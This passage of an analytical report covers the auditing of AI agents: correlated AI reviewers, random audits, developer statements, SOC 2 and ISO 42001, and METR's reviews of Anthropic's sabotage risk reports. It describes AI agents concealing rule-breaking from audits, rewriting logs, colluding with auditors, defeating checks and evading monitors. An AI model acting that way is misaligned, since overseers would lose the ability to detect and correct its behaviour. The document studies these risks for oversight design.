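In the formula, the chance that both agents miss a forged invoice is 9.01 percent and the correlation is 0.89. An independent reviewer with the same 10 percent miss rate would have caught 90 of the 100 invoices, and the team would have reported 54.

The three values are stated assumptions, not measurements. They also nearly determine the result, because assuming that 90 percent of misses are shared means the reviewer can catch at most 10 percent of them. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the shared proportion from 80 to 95 percent and the reporting rate from 40 to 80 percent, the result ranged from 2.0 to 15.7 percent. A company shouldn't quote 5.9 percent as the detection rate of its own internal audit.

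The comparison between different audits is more useful. The table gives the share of missed faults that each audit would find and report in the model:

| Audit | Grades for control, components and evidence | Hidden instruction | Duplicate with a changed payee | Rewritten log | Collusion between agent and auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
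| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different components, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, different components, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, different components, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |

The zeros follow from assuming that rewritten logs and collusion leave no usable trace unless the records reveal tampering. Under that assumption, even a regulator's auditor with excellent tools can't detect either one in ordinary logs.

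An outside firm that uses the company's own model also does much worse than an internal team with different components and better records. This comparison depends heavily on the internal team reporting its findings fairly honestly. If it reported only one finding in ten, its worst result would drop to 8.6 percent, slightly below the outside firm's.

The table also shows a weakness in the lowest-grade rule. The internal team with attested records has an overall grade of 1 and a worst result of 51.6 percent, but an audit graded 2 on all three scales would have a worst result of only 45.8 percent. A 2 for control and a 2 for evidence don't represent the same amount of protection. Averaging the grades would be worse. Across all 64 possible combinations, the average overstated the protection in 92 percent of cases, while the lowest grade did so in 27 percent. Readers should therefore get all three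 grades as well as the overall one, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend.

The model leaves out false alarms and faults that the human team finds by checking invoices itself. It also relies on companies to report truthfully which components they use. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose an experiment to replace the declared values with measured ones, by planting known faults and recording which ones each reviewer misses.

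The purchasing company could run a small version of this test by submitting the same 200 forged invoices to a test copy of the agent and to the reviewing agent. Suppose each misses 20, and 17 of the missed invoices are the same. The reviewer has caught 90 percent of all the forgeries but only 3 of the 20 that the first agent missed, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.83. Twenty missed invoices are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that the company needs a different reviewer.

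Replacing the reviewer's model with one from another developer would help, but ordinary code would be better where it can do the check. A program that compares the order, invoice and delivery note has no language model to fool. It can still fail together with the agent if both get their data through the same faulty connection, or if the people who wrote the program and configured the agent misunderstood the same rule.

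### Random audits of agents that can hide evidence

An agent that expects an audit may behave better, or it may get better at hiding what it does. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to work out when each happens. In the model, a provider writes the agent's objective, including the penalties, and decides how often to inspect. The agent decides whether to break the rules and how much effort to put into concealment.

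The model builds on a standard result in the economics of crime. A penalty deters an offence if the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it exceeds the gain. A large enough penalty can therefore make up for rare inspections. A person's wealth limits the fine they can pay, but that limit doesn't apply when a provider sets an agent's penalties in points.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why more inspection can have both effects. Suppose the penalty is 200 points. An agent can use 3 points of effort to hide an offence so well that an audit has only a 10 percent chance of finding it. One agent would gain 3 points from breaking a rule, and another would gain 5.

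| Chance of an audit | Agent that would gain 3 points | Agent that would gain 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Breaks the rule openly | Breaks the rule openly |
| 2% | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule and hides it |

When the chance of an audit is 1 percent, the average penalty for an open offence is 2 points. Both agents gain by offending, and hiding isn't worth the effort because it would reduce the average penalty by only 1.8 points. At 2 percent, the average penalty rises to 4 points. This deters the first agent, but the second still gains by offending, and it now hides the offence because 3 points of effort reduce its average penalty by 3.6 points. Doubling inspections has therefore reduced the provider's chance of catching the remaining offender from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. If an auditor detects fewer violations after adding inspections, this may be partly because the agents are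 hiding them better.

Rare audits can still deter both agents if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 2,500 points and audits of 1 percent of runs, the second agent would gain 5 points but lose 5.5 on average, 3 in effort and 2.5 in penalties even after hiding the offence. Gans and Holden find that this works for every type of agent in their model if some evidence survives concealment and the agent can't learn in advance which runs the provider will inspect.

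No penalty is large enough if the agent loses fewer points by erasing all the evidence than it gains by cheating. In the example, the second agent would lose 3 points by hiding the evidence, gain 5 by cheating and never be penalized. The provider would have to increase the points lost by hiding evidence or reduce the gain from cheating. It could reduce the gain by giving 2.5 points to an agent that stops and reports that its task is impossible. Cheating would then earn the agent only 2.5 points more than stopping, which is less than the 3 points it would lose by hiding the evidence.

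Gans and Holden think these conditions explain what went wrong before the Hugging Face attack. The agents expected a check on how they had solved their tasks and looked for ways to defeat it, although OpenAI's scorer made no such check. This fits the model, but one incident that Gans and Holden already knew about is a weak test of it. Market Business News notes that the paper's result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate.

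The model also assumes that the agent understands the rules and weighs penalties against gains. That may be reasonable for an AI model in training, when penalties change its later behaviour. It is less reasonable for the purchasing company's agent, because the company rents the AI model and doesn't write its training objective. Adding "you will lose 2,500 points" to the prompt may or may not affect the agent.

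The conditions about evidence apply more widely. The company can store its records where the agent can't change them and choose which payments to check only after the agent has made them. It can also let the agent pass an unmatched invoice to staff without counting that as a failure.

Random selection is useful even alongside alarms. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends it because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect to be checked. For example, if the company inspected only payments above 3,000 dollars, it would learn very little about an agent that misbehaved on smaller ones.

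### The case for AI reviewers

The evidence so far is unfavorable to AI reviewers, but people have a serious disadvantage too, because they can read only a small part of what agents produce. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word.) Even if the average were only a million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for each transcript, or 65,000 hours in all. The investigators used AI for the analysis, which cost roughly 400,000 dollars.

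An AI reviewer that misses most errors can still find more of them than people checking a sample, because it can read every record. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 100 wrong payments in a month, and people check a random 300 of its 10,000 invoices without error. They will find three of the wrong payments on average. An AI reviewer from the agent's own model family would find about ten if it read every invoice, even with the pessimistic values behind the 5.9 percent result. A model from a different developer would find about 51, based on Ghanem and Al-Bander's figures.

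But the company wouldn't know whether the ten payments were all the wrong ones or only 10 percent of them. People can estimate the total by checking a random sample, including errors the AI can't recognise. The company can get both benefits if the AI reads every invoice and people then check a random 300 of those it passed. If 90 wrong payments remain, the reviewers have about a 93 percent chance of finding at least one.

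AI reviewers also do better with complete records. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), researchers gave a panel of three AI reviewers the agents' full records, and the panel caught 21 of 33 violations it had previously missed.

False alarms can offset much of this advantage. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) found in an economic model of regulation that more AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When people with limited time have to review the flags, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. If the purchasing company's reviewer wrongly flagged 1 percent of good invoices, staff would have about 100 false alarms a month, or around 17 hours of work at ten minutes each. At 10 percent, checking them would be a full-time job, and whoever did it would soon be tempted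 to close alerts without reading them.

The company could also save money by having a cheap check decide which records an AI reviewer reads in full. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), this cut token use by 82 percent in one simulated system and 86 percent in another. The selective audit still caught every attack and raised no false alarms, but each simulation had only ten attacks and ten harmless runs. Selective auditing also weakens the case for AI reviewers, because the reviewer no longer reads everything and would miss a forged invoice that the cheap check didn't flag.

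Finally, Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* raises the possibility that the agent's explanation might persuade an AI reviewer. As with a human approver, the company can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer the original documents before the agent's reasons. Ghanem and Al-Bander would also grade the reviewing agent on their three scales, as they would a human auditor. They would have a named person sign the opinion, and that person needs the authority to refuse.

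## How much weight a developer's statement carries

Independent records and reviewers can establish what the purchasing agent did, but they provide little information about how the developer trained the model or what the developer's tests found. On those matters, the auditor often has only a developer representation, which is a statement by a system's maker about how it built or tested the system, or how the system behaves. The statement may be addressed to an auditor, a customer or the public.

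Suppose the purchasing company sends the developer a questionnaire and gets five answers:

- Design: "We trained the model to ignore instructions hidden in documents."
- Configuration: "Your account runs version 4.2 with the fraud filter on."
- Test results: "In our tests, the model resisted 99 percent of hidden instructions."
- Absence of incidents: "We know of no incidents in which the model caused a customer a loss."
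- Future conduct: "We will give you 30 days' notice before we replace the model."

All five answers may be honest, but they aren't equally useful. An auditor could probably check the filter in an afternoon, whereas nobody can check today whether the developer will give notice next year.

### Why auditors need a signed statement and more

Accountants have a settled rule about statements of this kind, set out in the international standard ISA 580 and in the Australian auditing standards board's version, *ASA 580 Written Representations* (AUASB, 2018). Auditors must ask managers to confirm in writing that they have handed over all relevant information and recorded every transaction. Auditors need this confirmation, but it is never enough on its own for any matter it covers, and getting a reliable one doesn't reduce their other work.

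US auditors follow the PCAOB's *AS 2805* when they rely on statements by a company's management. An earlier PCAOB text calls these statements "not a substitute" for audit procedures. ISAE 3000, the IAASB standard that would apply to most audits of agents, has the same rule and adds that a statement can't replace other evidence the auditor could reasonably expect to find.

Auditors need the statement because no other procedure can establish some facts. An auditor can read every file the company provides and still not know whether it withheld one, so the auditor has to ask. The AUASB also expects managers to think harder about a statement they have to sign than about an answer they give in conversation. If they change the wording or refuse to sign, the auditor knows that something may be wrong.

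A developer's statement isn't enough because it comes from the party whose work the auditor is examining. The IAASB treats evidence as generally more reliable when it comes from outside that party, and when the auditor observes something directly rather than asking about it. PCAOB inspectors count it as a deficiency when auditors respond to a risk of fraud only by asking questions, according to *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The PCAOB also tells auditors to assume neither that management is honest nor that it is dishonest.

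The weight of a statement also depends on who signs it. The IAASB requires the auditor to consider whether the signers can be expected to know about the matter. Under ISA 580, managers may ask specialists, such as engineers, before they sign, and the auditor may want them to confirm in the letter that they did. An auditor could sensibly ask the same of an AI developer. In early July 2026, the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response might honestly have signed a statement that they knew of no message board among the company's agents, although other staff had found one on 27 June.

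Managers should sign the statement as close as practicable to the date of the auditor's report, but not after it. The statement has to cover the whole period the report covers, so a chief executive who joined in October still signs for the earlier months. A March letter about version 4.1 of the purchasing agent is no evidence about the version that replaced it in June.

How thoroughly an auditor must check a developer's answers depends on the level of assurance. When accountants review a company's quarterly figures, which takes much less work than an audit, the PCAOB doesn't ordinarily require them to corroborate what managers tell them, only to consider whether the answers are reasonable and consistent with the rest of their work. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect auditors to rely more on information from the developer at the lower of their AI Assurance Levels. Readers of a limited-assurance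 report on an agent should therefore check how much of it comes from the developer's answers.

### Refusals and contradictions

Suppose the company's treasurer writes that nobody changed the payment limit all year, but the bank's log shows a change on 14 May. ISA 580 requires the auditor to try to resolve the contradiction, for example by asking the bank who requested the change. The treasurer may have forgotten it. If the auditor can't resolve the contradiction, they have to reconsider the treasurer's competence and integrity, and the reliability of everything else the treasurer has said.

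If managers refuse to sign, the auditor discusses the refusal with them and reconsiders how far to trust their other statements. The IAASB counts the refusal as evidence. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor can't give a clean opinion after a refusal, which is ordinarily enough reason to give no opinion or to withdraw. ISA 580 is stricter about the basic confirmations. The auditor must not give an opinion if managers won't confirm that they provided all the information, or if the auditor doubts their integrity too much to believe them.

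Managers who change the wording of a statement aren't always refusing to give it. The AUASB gives the example of managers who confirm that they provided everything "except for information destroyed in a fire". The auditor can believe them and still lack the evidence. Similarly, a company with an agent might write that it provided "all logs, except those our system deletes after 30 days". The auditor could rely on that statement but would still be missing eleven months of logs for a one-year audit.

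A developer's letter also can't replace a test that the auditor needs but isn't allowed to run. If the developer won't let the auditor test the fraud filter, its written assurance that the filter works isn't enough. The PCAOB applies this rule to any matter that is material to the accounts.

These rules fit the purchasing company better than the developer. The company's managers are responsible for its payments, so they sign the letter, but they know little about how the model works. The developer knows much more and has no obligation to the auditor. The IAASB describes a similar problem, in which a user hires an auditor to examine public information but has no relationship with the responsible party that would oblige that party to reply. The auditor may then be unable to get the evidence. This limits the audit only if no other procedure would suffice. If the claim is that no single payment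 exceeded 5,000 dollars without approval, the auditor can rely on the bank and staff approvals without evidence from the developer.

### What would corroborate each kind of claim

| Kind of claim | Best practical check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Inspection of training records, if the developer allows it | Whether the training worked |
| Configuration | Inspection of the settings, and a test invoice that the filter should stop | Changes after the inspection |
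| Test results | Re-performance on the company's own invoices | Tests the developer ran but didn't publish |
| Absence of incidents | Planted incidents, and confirmation from banks and other customers | Incidents that nobody noticed |
| Future conduct | None yet; the developer's past record is indirect evidence | Whether the developer will keep its word |

Customers rarely get to see training records. For many design claims, they can instead test the behavior they care about, such as whether the model ignores hidden instructions. But testing the model's answers can't confirm other claims, such as a developer's statement that it never trained the model on customers' invoices. If the model repeated a customer's invoice word for word, that would be evidence against the claim, but it may have learned from invoices even if it never repeats one.

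Developers' statements about configuration are the easiest to check, at least on the day of the audit. The version number in the agent's log is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developer's own software supplies it. The company's weekly run of 300 invoices, which it already uses to detect unannounced changes, provides a separate check.

The auditor checks a test result by repeating the test. Suppose the company hides instructions in 300 of its own invoices. If the model resists 99 percent of these attacks, as the developer claims, it should obey about three, with only about a 1 percent chance of obeying eight or more. A result of eight would be a strong reason not to use the developer's figure, but it wouldn't prove the figure false, because the developer may have tested easier attacks. The auditor should therefore ask how many attacks the developer tried, where they came from and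 which version it tested. The PCAOB expects the auditor to do more work when managers explain an unusual result too vaguely, and a "99 percent" claim without these details is vague in the same way.

Confirmation by a third party helps only if that party knows the answer. The IAASB warns that an outside source may be neither knowledgeable nor objective. For example, another customer who reports no losses may have no way of detecting them. How a document reaches the auditor also matters. If the purchasing company emails the auditor a laboratory's report on the model, somebody may have edited the file or attached an old version. The simplest precaution is to get the report directly from the laboratory. WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) explains that, for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate the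 reliability of outside information that a company provides electronically.

Promises are the hardest statements to corroborate. Even after testing a process, auditors who follow ISAE 3000 draw no conclusion about whether it will keep working. For stated intentions, the AUASB suggests checking whether managers have carried out earlier ones, why they chose this course, whether they can follow it and whether anything contradicts it. If the developer has replaced the model four times, giving 30 days' notice three times and two hours' notice once for an urgent security repair, the purchasing company should plan for two hours' notice.

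### "We know of no incidents"

In the PCAOB's sample letter, managers write that they "have no knowledge of any fraud or suspected fraud" in several categories. This wording is fair because nobody can honestly promise more than they know, but a company that never looked for fraud could sign it as easily as one that looked hard.

Suppose that, before hearing from the developer, the auditor thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the model caused no customer a loss last year. Suppose also that if there was an incident, the developer's monitoring had a 20 percent chance of catching it, and that the developer always reports what it finds. The auditor can then imagine 1,000 developers in the same position:

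1. In 900 cases there was no incident, and the developer truthfully reports none.
2. In 100 cases there was one. The monitoring catches 20 of these, and the developer reports them.
3. In the other 80 cases the developer has noticed nothing, so it also reports none.

Altogether 980 developers say they know of no incidents, and 900 of them are right. The statement has raised the auditor's confidence from 90 percent to 91.8. If the monitoring catches 95 percent of incidents, only five developers are honestly mistaken, and confidence rises to 99.4 percent. In general, if p is the auditor's starting probability of no incident and c is the chance that the monitoring catches one,

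P(no incident, given the statement) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

| Chance that monitoring catches an incident | Confidence after the statement, starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| 20% | 91.8% | 55.6% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 99.4% | 95.2% |

Whether the developer reports what it finds matters most when its monitoring is good. If monitoring catches 95 percent of incidents, a statement from a developer that hides half of what it finds raises the auditor's confidence only to 94.5 percent, and a statement from one that hides everything doesn't raise it at all. If monitoring catches 20 percent, even a fully honest developer's statement raises confidence by less than two percentage points. An auditor who investigates the developer's integrity but not its monitoring may therefore miss that the monitoring is too weak for the statement to carry much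 weight.

The developer could measure the catch rate by planting incidents. If its staff catch 19 of 20, the best estimate is 95 percent, but a sample this small is also consistent with a true rate of about 75 percent. At that rate the auditor's confidence would be 97.3 percent, still a large improvement on 90. The planted incidents have to resemble the real ones, because a monitor that catches stolen passwords may miss an agent that pays forged invoices.

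The statement is also better evidence against many incidents than against one. Suppose there were either no incidents or ten, and the monitoring had an independent 20 percent chance of catching each. It would miss all ten only about 11 percent of the time, so confidence that there were none would rise to 98.8 percent. But if the monitoring misses incidents because it doesn't cover payments, it will miss all ten, and the statement is no better evidence against ten incidents than against one.

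Finally, the weight of a statement about incidents depends on what counts as an incident. A developer that counts only single losses above 10,000 dollars could never record one from the purchasing agent, which can't pay more than 5,000 dollars at a time. Its statement that no incidents occurred would be true whatever the agent did, so it wouldn't be evidence. The PCAOB's model letter avoids part of this problem by also covering suspicions, and allegations from employees, former employees, regulators and others. An auditor could ask a developer for every complaint about lost money and decide afterwards which ones count.

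### When the customer can't inspect the model

The purchasing company rents its model and will probably never see the training records or the developer's monitoring. It may instead receive documents, most likely including a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a system card. Each covers something different, and none covers the purchasing agent as a whole.

#### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service provider's controls. The CAQ, an association for US auditors, lists customers among the users of these reports (CAQ, 2022). The accountant always examines security, and the provider may add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively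 over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is much more useful to a customer.

A good SOC 2 report is real evidence that the developer limits which employees can read customers' invoices, but little evidence that the model reads the invoices correctly. Accountants measure processing integrity against what the provider has promised its customers, and a model developer is unlikely to promise that every answer will be right.

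Readers can easily miss two exclusions from the report. Under the "carve-out" method, the developer leaves out its suppliers' controls. If it runs the model in another company's data centre, the customer needs that company's report too. The report also lists complementary user entity controls, which the developer assumes its customers operate. These might include keeping access keys secret and removing access when employees leave. If a customer shares one key among five programs, its data may be unsafe even if the accountant's opinion is favourable. The customer should add each of these controls to its risk-to-control map and assign it an owner.

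The period a report covers can also leave a gap. If the report ends in September and the customer's financial year ends in December, the developer may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since September. The letter comes from the developer's managers, not its accountant, so for those three months the customer again relies on a developer's statement.

#### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

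ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for the system an organisation uses to manage AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. A certification body checks that the organisation has such a system and follows it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year.

The certificate is evidence that the developer has someone responsible for assessing risks and a process for doing so. It doesn't certify any model. A developer could follow its process faithfully, accept a 2 percent failure rate and keep its certificate, even if that rate would be ruinous for a customer who pays 10,000 invoices a month.

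The customer should read the scope on the certificate, because the certificate may cover only one product or office. The developer also has to keep a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted or excluded and the reasons. That document is more informative than the certificate, and the customer can ask for a copy. But the customer still has to assess the risks of its own use, which the certificate doesn't cover.

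#### System cards

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some cards include results from outside testers. Of the three documents, the system card is the most informative about how the model behaves, but it is the only one on which no independent auditor gives an opinion.

The system card describes the model in the set-ups that the developer tested, which can't include the purchasing company's prompt, supplier file or eight months of accumulated memory. It may also report results that depend on something the customer has to provide. GPT-5.6 Sol's better result on unauthorised transactions, for example, depended on OpenAI's confirmation policy, so a company that relies on that result without using the policy is missing a control. SOC 2 reports list the controls that customers must provide, but system cards usually don't.

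| Document | Good evidence that | Poor evidence that | Work left to the purchasing company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The developer protected customers' data during the period | The model reads invoices correctly | Protecting its keys and removing old accounts |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The developer has a process for managing AI risks | Any particular model is safe | Assessing the risks of paying invoices |
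| System card | The developer obtained certain results in certain set-ups | The purchasing agent will behave the same way | Testing the agent with its own tools and instructions |

Procurement staff can easily assume that a folder full of a developer's documents answers all their questions. A quick way to check is to write down one risk, such as a forged invoice with a false bank account, and look for a page that addresses it, which may not exist.

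### What the contract adds

At least one major AI provider doesn't back its claims with money. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, describes how the provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The law may not help those customers much either. Under a leading statement of US agency law, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, so a company can't blame its AI agent for ordering the wrong goods. In nearly every US state, a contract formed by an electronic agent can bind the company even if no employee reviewed it.

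Terms like these change how much an error in the developer's claim would cost and who would pay. Suppose 200 invoices a year contain hidden instructions, obeying each one would cost the company 4,900 dollars, and no other control would stop the payment. If the model resists 99 percent of them, the company loses 9,800 dollars a year. If it actually resists only 90 percent, the company loses 98,000 dollars, while the developer's income stays the same.

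The developer may still believe its own figure, since a supplier that can't see how customers use its product has good reason to refuse unlimited liability even if the product is excellent. A refusal to stand behind a narrow claim is more informative. The purchasing company could ask for a contractual promise of 30 days' notice, with a stated exception for urgent repairs, or of a report within three days of any incident that affects the company's version. The developer controls both, so if it advertises them but won't put them in the contract, the company shouldn't depend on them.

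The law may shift some of the risk back to developers. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill under which both the companies that build agents and those that run them could face civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. If it passes, the purchasing company could still be liable in such cases, alongside the developer.

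### The case for relying on developers

A customer who wants to rely on the developer can argue that the developer knows more about the model than anyone else and could lose a lot of money in court over a false statement. By this argument, the developer won't publish a statement it knows to be false, so what it publishes is probably true.

A developer knows more than outsiders about an agent's training and internal tests, which outsiders seldom see, but it has never seen the purchasing company's supplier file or emails. The developer is also made up of thousands of people, so an engineer may know about a problem that the person writing the system card has never heard of.

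Developers also face legal risk. According to Dickinson Wright, the US Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against companies that overstate how safe or accurate their AI is. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants the company barred from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable. But this risk applies mainly to claims that somebody could prove false, such as "the model resisted 1,980 of 2,000 attacks", and much less to vague ones such as "the model has robust protections". A cautious lawyer will prefer the vague claim, so legal risk may make developers' statements vaguer as well as more honest.

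The weakest step is inferring that a statement is probably true because the developer doesn't know it to be false. As the incident example showed, an honest developer with poor monitoring can be wrong. The law may even give developers a reason not to look too closely, since US hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct. The risk of negligence claims gives them a reason to look, because a plaintiff can argue that the developer should have known.

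So the argument works well for a specific statement about something the developer measures directly and an outsider could later disprove, such as which version a customer's account was running in May. For a statement like "we know of no incidents", it supports the conclusion that the developer is sincere, but little else.

### The case against relying on developers

A sceptic can reply that the developer chose the tests, the threshold and the wording, and profits from a good result. The developer would therefore have found something favourable to publish even if the model were bad, so its statement is worthless.

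Selective publication alone can make a passed test much weaker evidence that a model is good. Suppose a good model passes every test, a bad one has a 30 percent chance of passing any given test, and the customer initially considers both equally likely. If the developer names one test in advance and the model passes, the customer's confidence that the model is good should rise from 50 to 77 percent. If the developer instead runs ten independent tests and publishes only one that the model passed, a bad model has a 97 percent chance of producing a pass to publish. The customer's confidence should then rise only to 51 percent, even though the published result may look the same.

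The threshold for success also matters. If a model resists 1,940 of 2,000 attacks, or 97 percent, a developer that had set a target of 99 percent would have to report a failure, but one that chose 95 percent after seeing the result could report a success. A developer's wording can also hide the number of attacks tested, since "The model blocked every attack in our standard set" could refer to 2,000 attacks or to twelve.

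Customers usually can't tell whether any of this happened. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Hiring outside testers doesn't entirely solve the problem, because developers can influence when those testers work, what they examine and what they publish.

Developers do publish results that make them look bad, as OpenAI did with Astra's ability to evade its monitors, so the sceptic's conclusion is too strong. A developer has little reason to invent such findings, so an auditor can give them more weight than favourable findings in the same document. The sceptic's argument is also weaker when the customer can repeat the test, because it then matters much less who chose the original one.

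A developer that wants customers to believe its favourable results can remove much of the doubt by publishing its tests and thresholds before running any tests, and then publishing every result. In the example, a customer who saw the model pass all ten tests could be almost certain that it was good, provided that the tests were independent.

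## What outside checks of developers' claims have found

Outsiders have only recently begun to check AI developers' claims against the developers' own records. METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has done several of these checks. What METR could see and what it was free to publish varied a lot between checks, and both affect how much a reader can conclude from each one.

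### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk" from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described nine ways this could happen, such as hiding weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of future models, and argued that the risk was very low.

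For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by one of its own teams, sample test data and interviews with key employees. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming the assumptions METR was relying on, much as an auditor asks managers to sign a letter. METR then asked follow-up questions, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers.

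METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was to Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the claim was mostly right but didn't cover simple reasoning, which a model might use to act on a bad goal without writing anything down. It considered this unlikely in Opus 4.

An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. The fixes improved the report for readers, but they make the company's unaided reasoning look better than it was. The first draft is therefore more useful to an auditor deciding how far to trust the next report. In 2026, METR addressed this by publishing separate reviews of Anthropic's original and revised texts and recommending that people read the review of the original.

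#### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote a similar report in February 2026 about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the revised text from March. For the review, METR read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe resulting from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it found significant problems with the report's reasoning.

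Anthropic's tests found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals of its own. This is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden such goals from the tests. METR marked that claim "Uncertain" but accepted Anthropic's other three general claims. METR expected the model to recognise artificial scenarios, and Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. Anthropic also hadn't said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion.

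Some of the most useful information came from Anthropic's private answers to METR. For example, Anthropic said that its scan of training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4 percent of them. Staff had looked at those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. After hearing this and the results of further scans, METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

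Anthropic also told METR about flaws in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected errors. This seems the right reaction. The flaws had made the model look more dangerous, so they weren't self-serving, but errors in either direction are evidence about how carefully a company checks its results.

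METR adds that it was more confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record, like a developer's statement that it knows of no incidents, is much weaker evidence against subtle sabotage than against crude misbehaviour that somebody would have noticed.

#### Automated research

In another report from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. It was persuaded by its own tests of the model and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

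Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that a model could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

One missing answer can change a survey's conclusion. Suppose the purchasing company asks 20 clerks whether the agent could do their job unaided, and 19 say no and one doesn't reply. Counting the missing reply as a "no" lowers the upper limit on the share of clerks who would say yes only from 14.6 to 13.9 percent. But if the missing clerk would have said yes, the upper limit is about 22 percent, and the company can no longer report that nobody thinks so. When a single "yes" would be alarming, an auditor should first follow up with the person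 who didn't answer.

### True claims and supported claims

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion all three times, but its opinion of the support for that conclusion varied:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view of the claim | METR's view of the support | What else METR relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agrees | Mostly adequate | Experience with earlier models |
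| Risk from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Agrees | Significant issues with the reasoning | Weeks of public use without a major incident |
| Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agrees | Inadequate | Its own tests and the lack of public reports |

A claim is true if it matches the facts, and supported if the evidence offered for it gives a careful reader good reason to believe it. Suppose the purchasing company claims that its agent pays fewer than 1 percent of invoices wrongly and offers 25 clean tests as proof. An auditor then checks 300 real payments and finds no errors. The claim now has good support, but from the auditor's checks rather than the company's tests.

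If the developer replaces the model with one that gets 5 percent of invoices wrong, the agent still has about a 28 percent chance of passing another 25 tests. If it passed, the company would repeat its claim with the same confidence, even though the claim would now be false.

METR's agreement is mainly evidence about the models it reviewed, but its criticisms are also relevant to the next model because they concern how Anthropic reaches its conclusions. Anthropic also wanted its sabotage reports to cover future models within a stated scope. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR mostly agreed that risk from those models would be low, but wanted to add that the argument would be much weaker if another major AI developer used a Claude model at scale with less thorough safeguards than Anthropic's.

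A customer deciding only whether to use Opus 4.6 this month needs to know only whether Anthropic's claim is true, and METR's extra evidence helps with that. A customer who plans to rely on Anthropic's next report also needs to know whether the company would have noticed if its claim were wrong.

### The Frontier Risk Report

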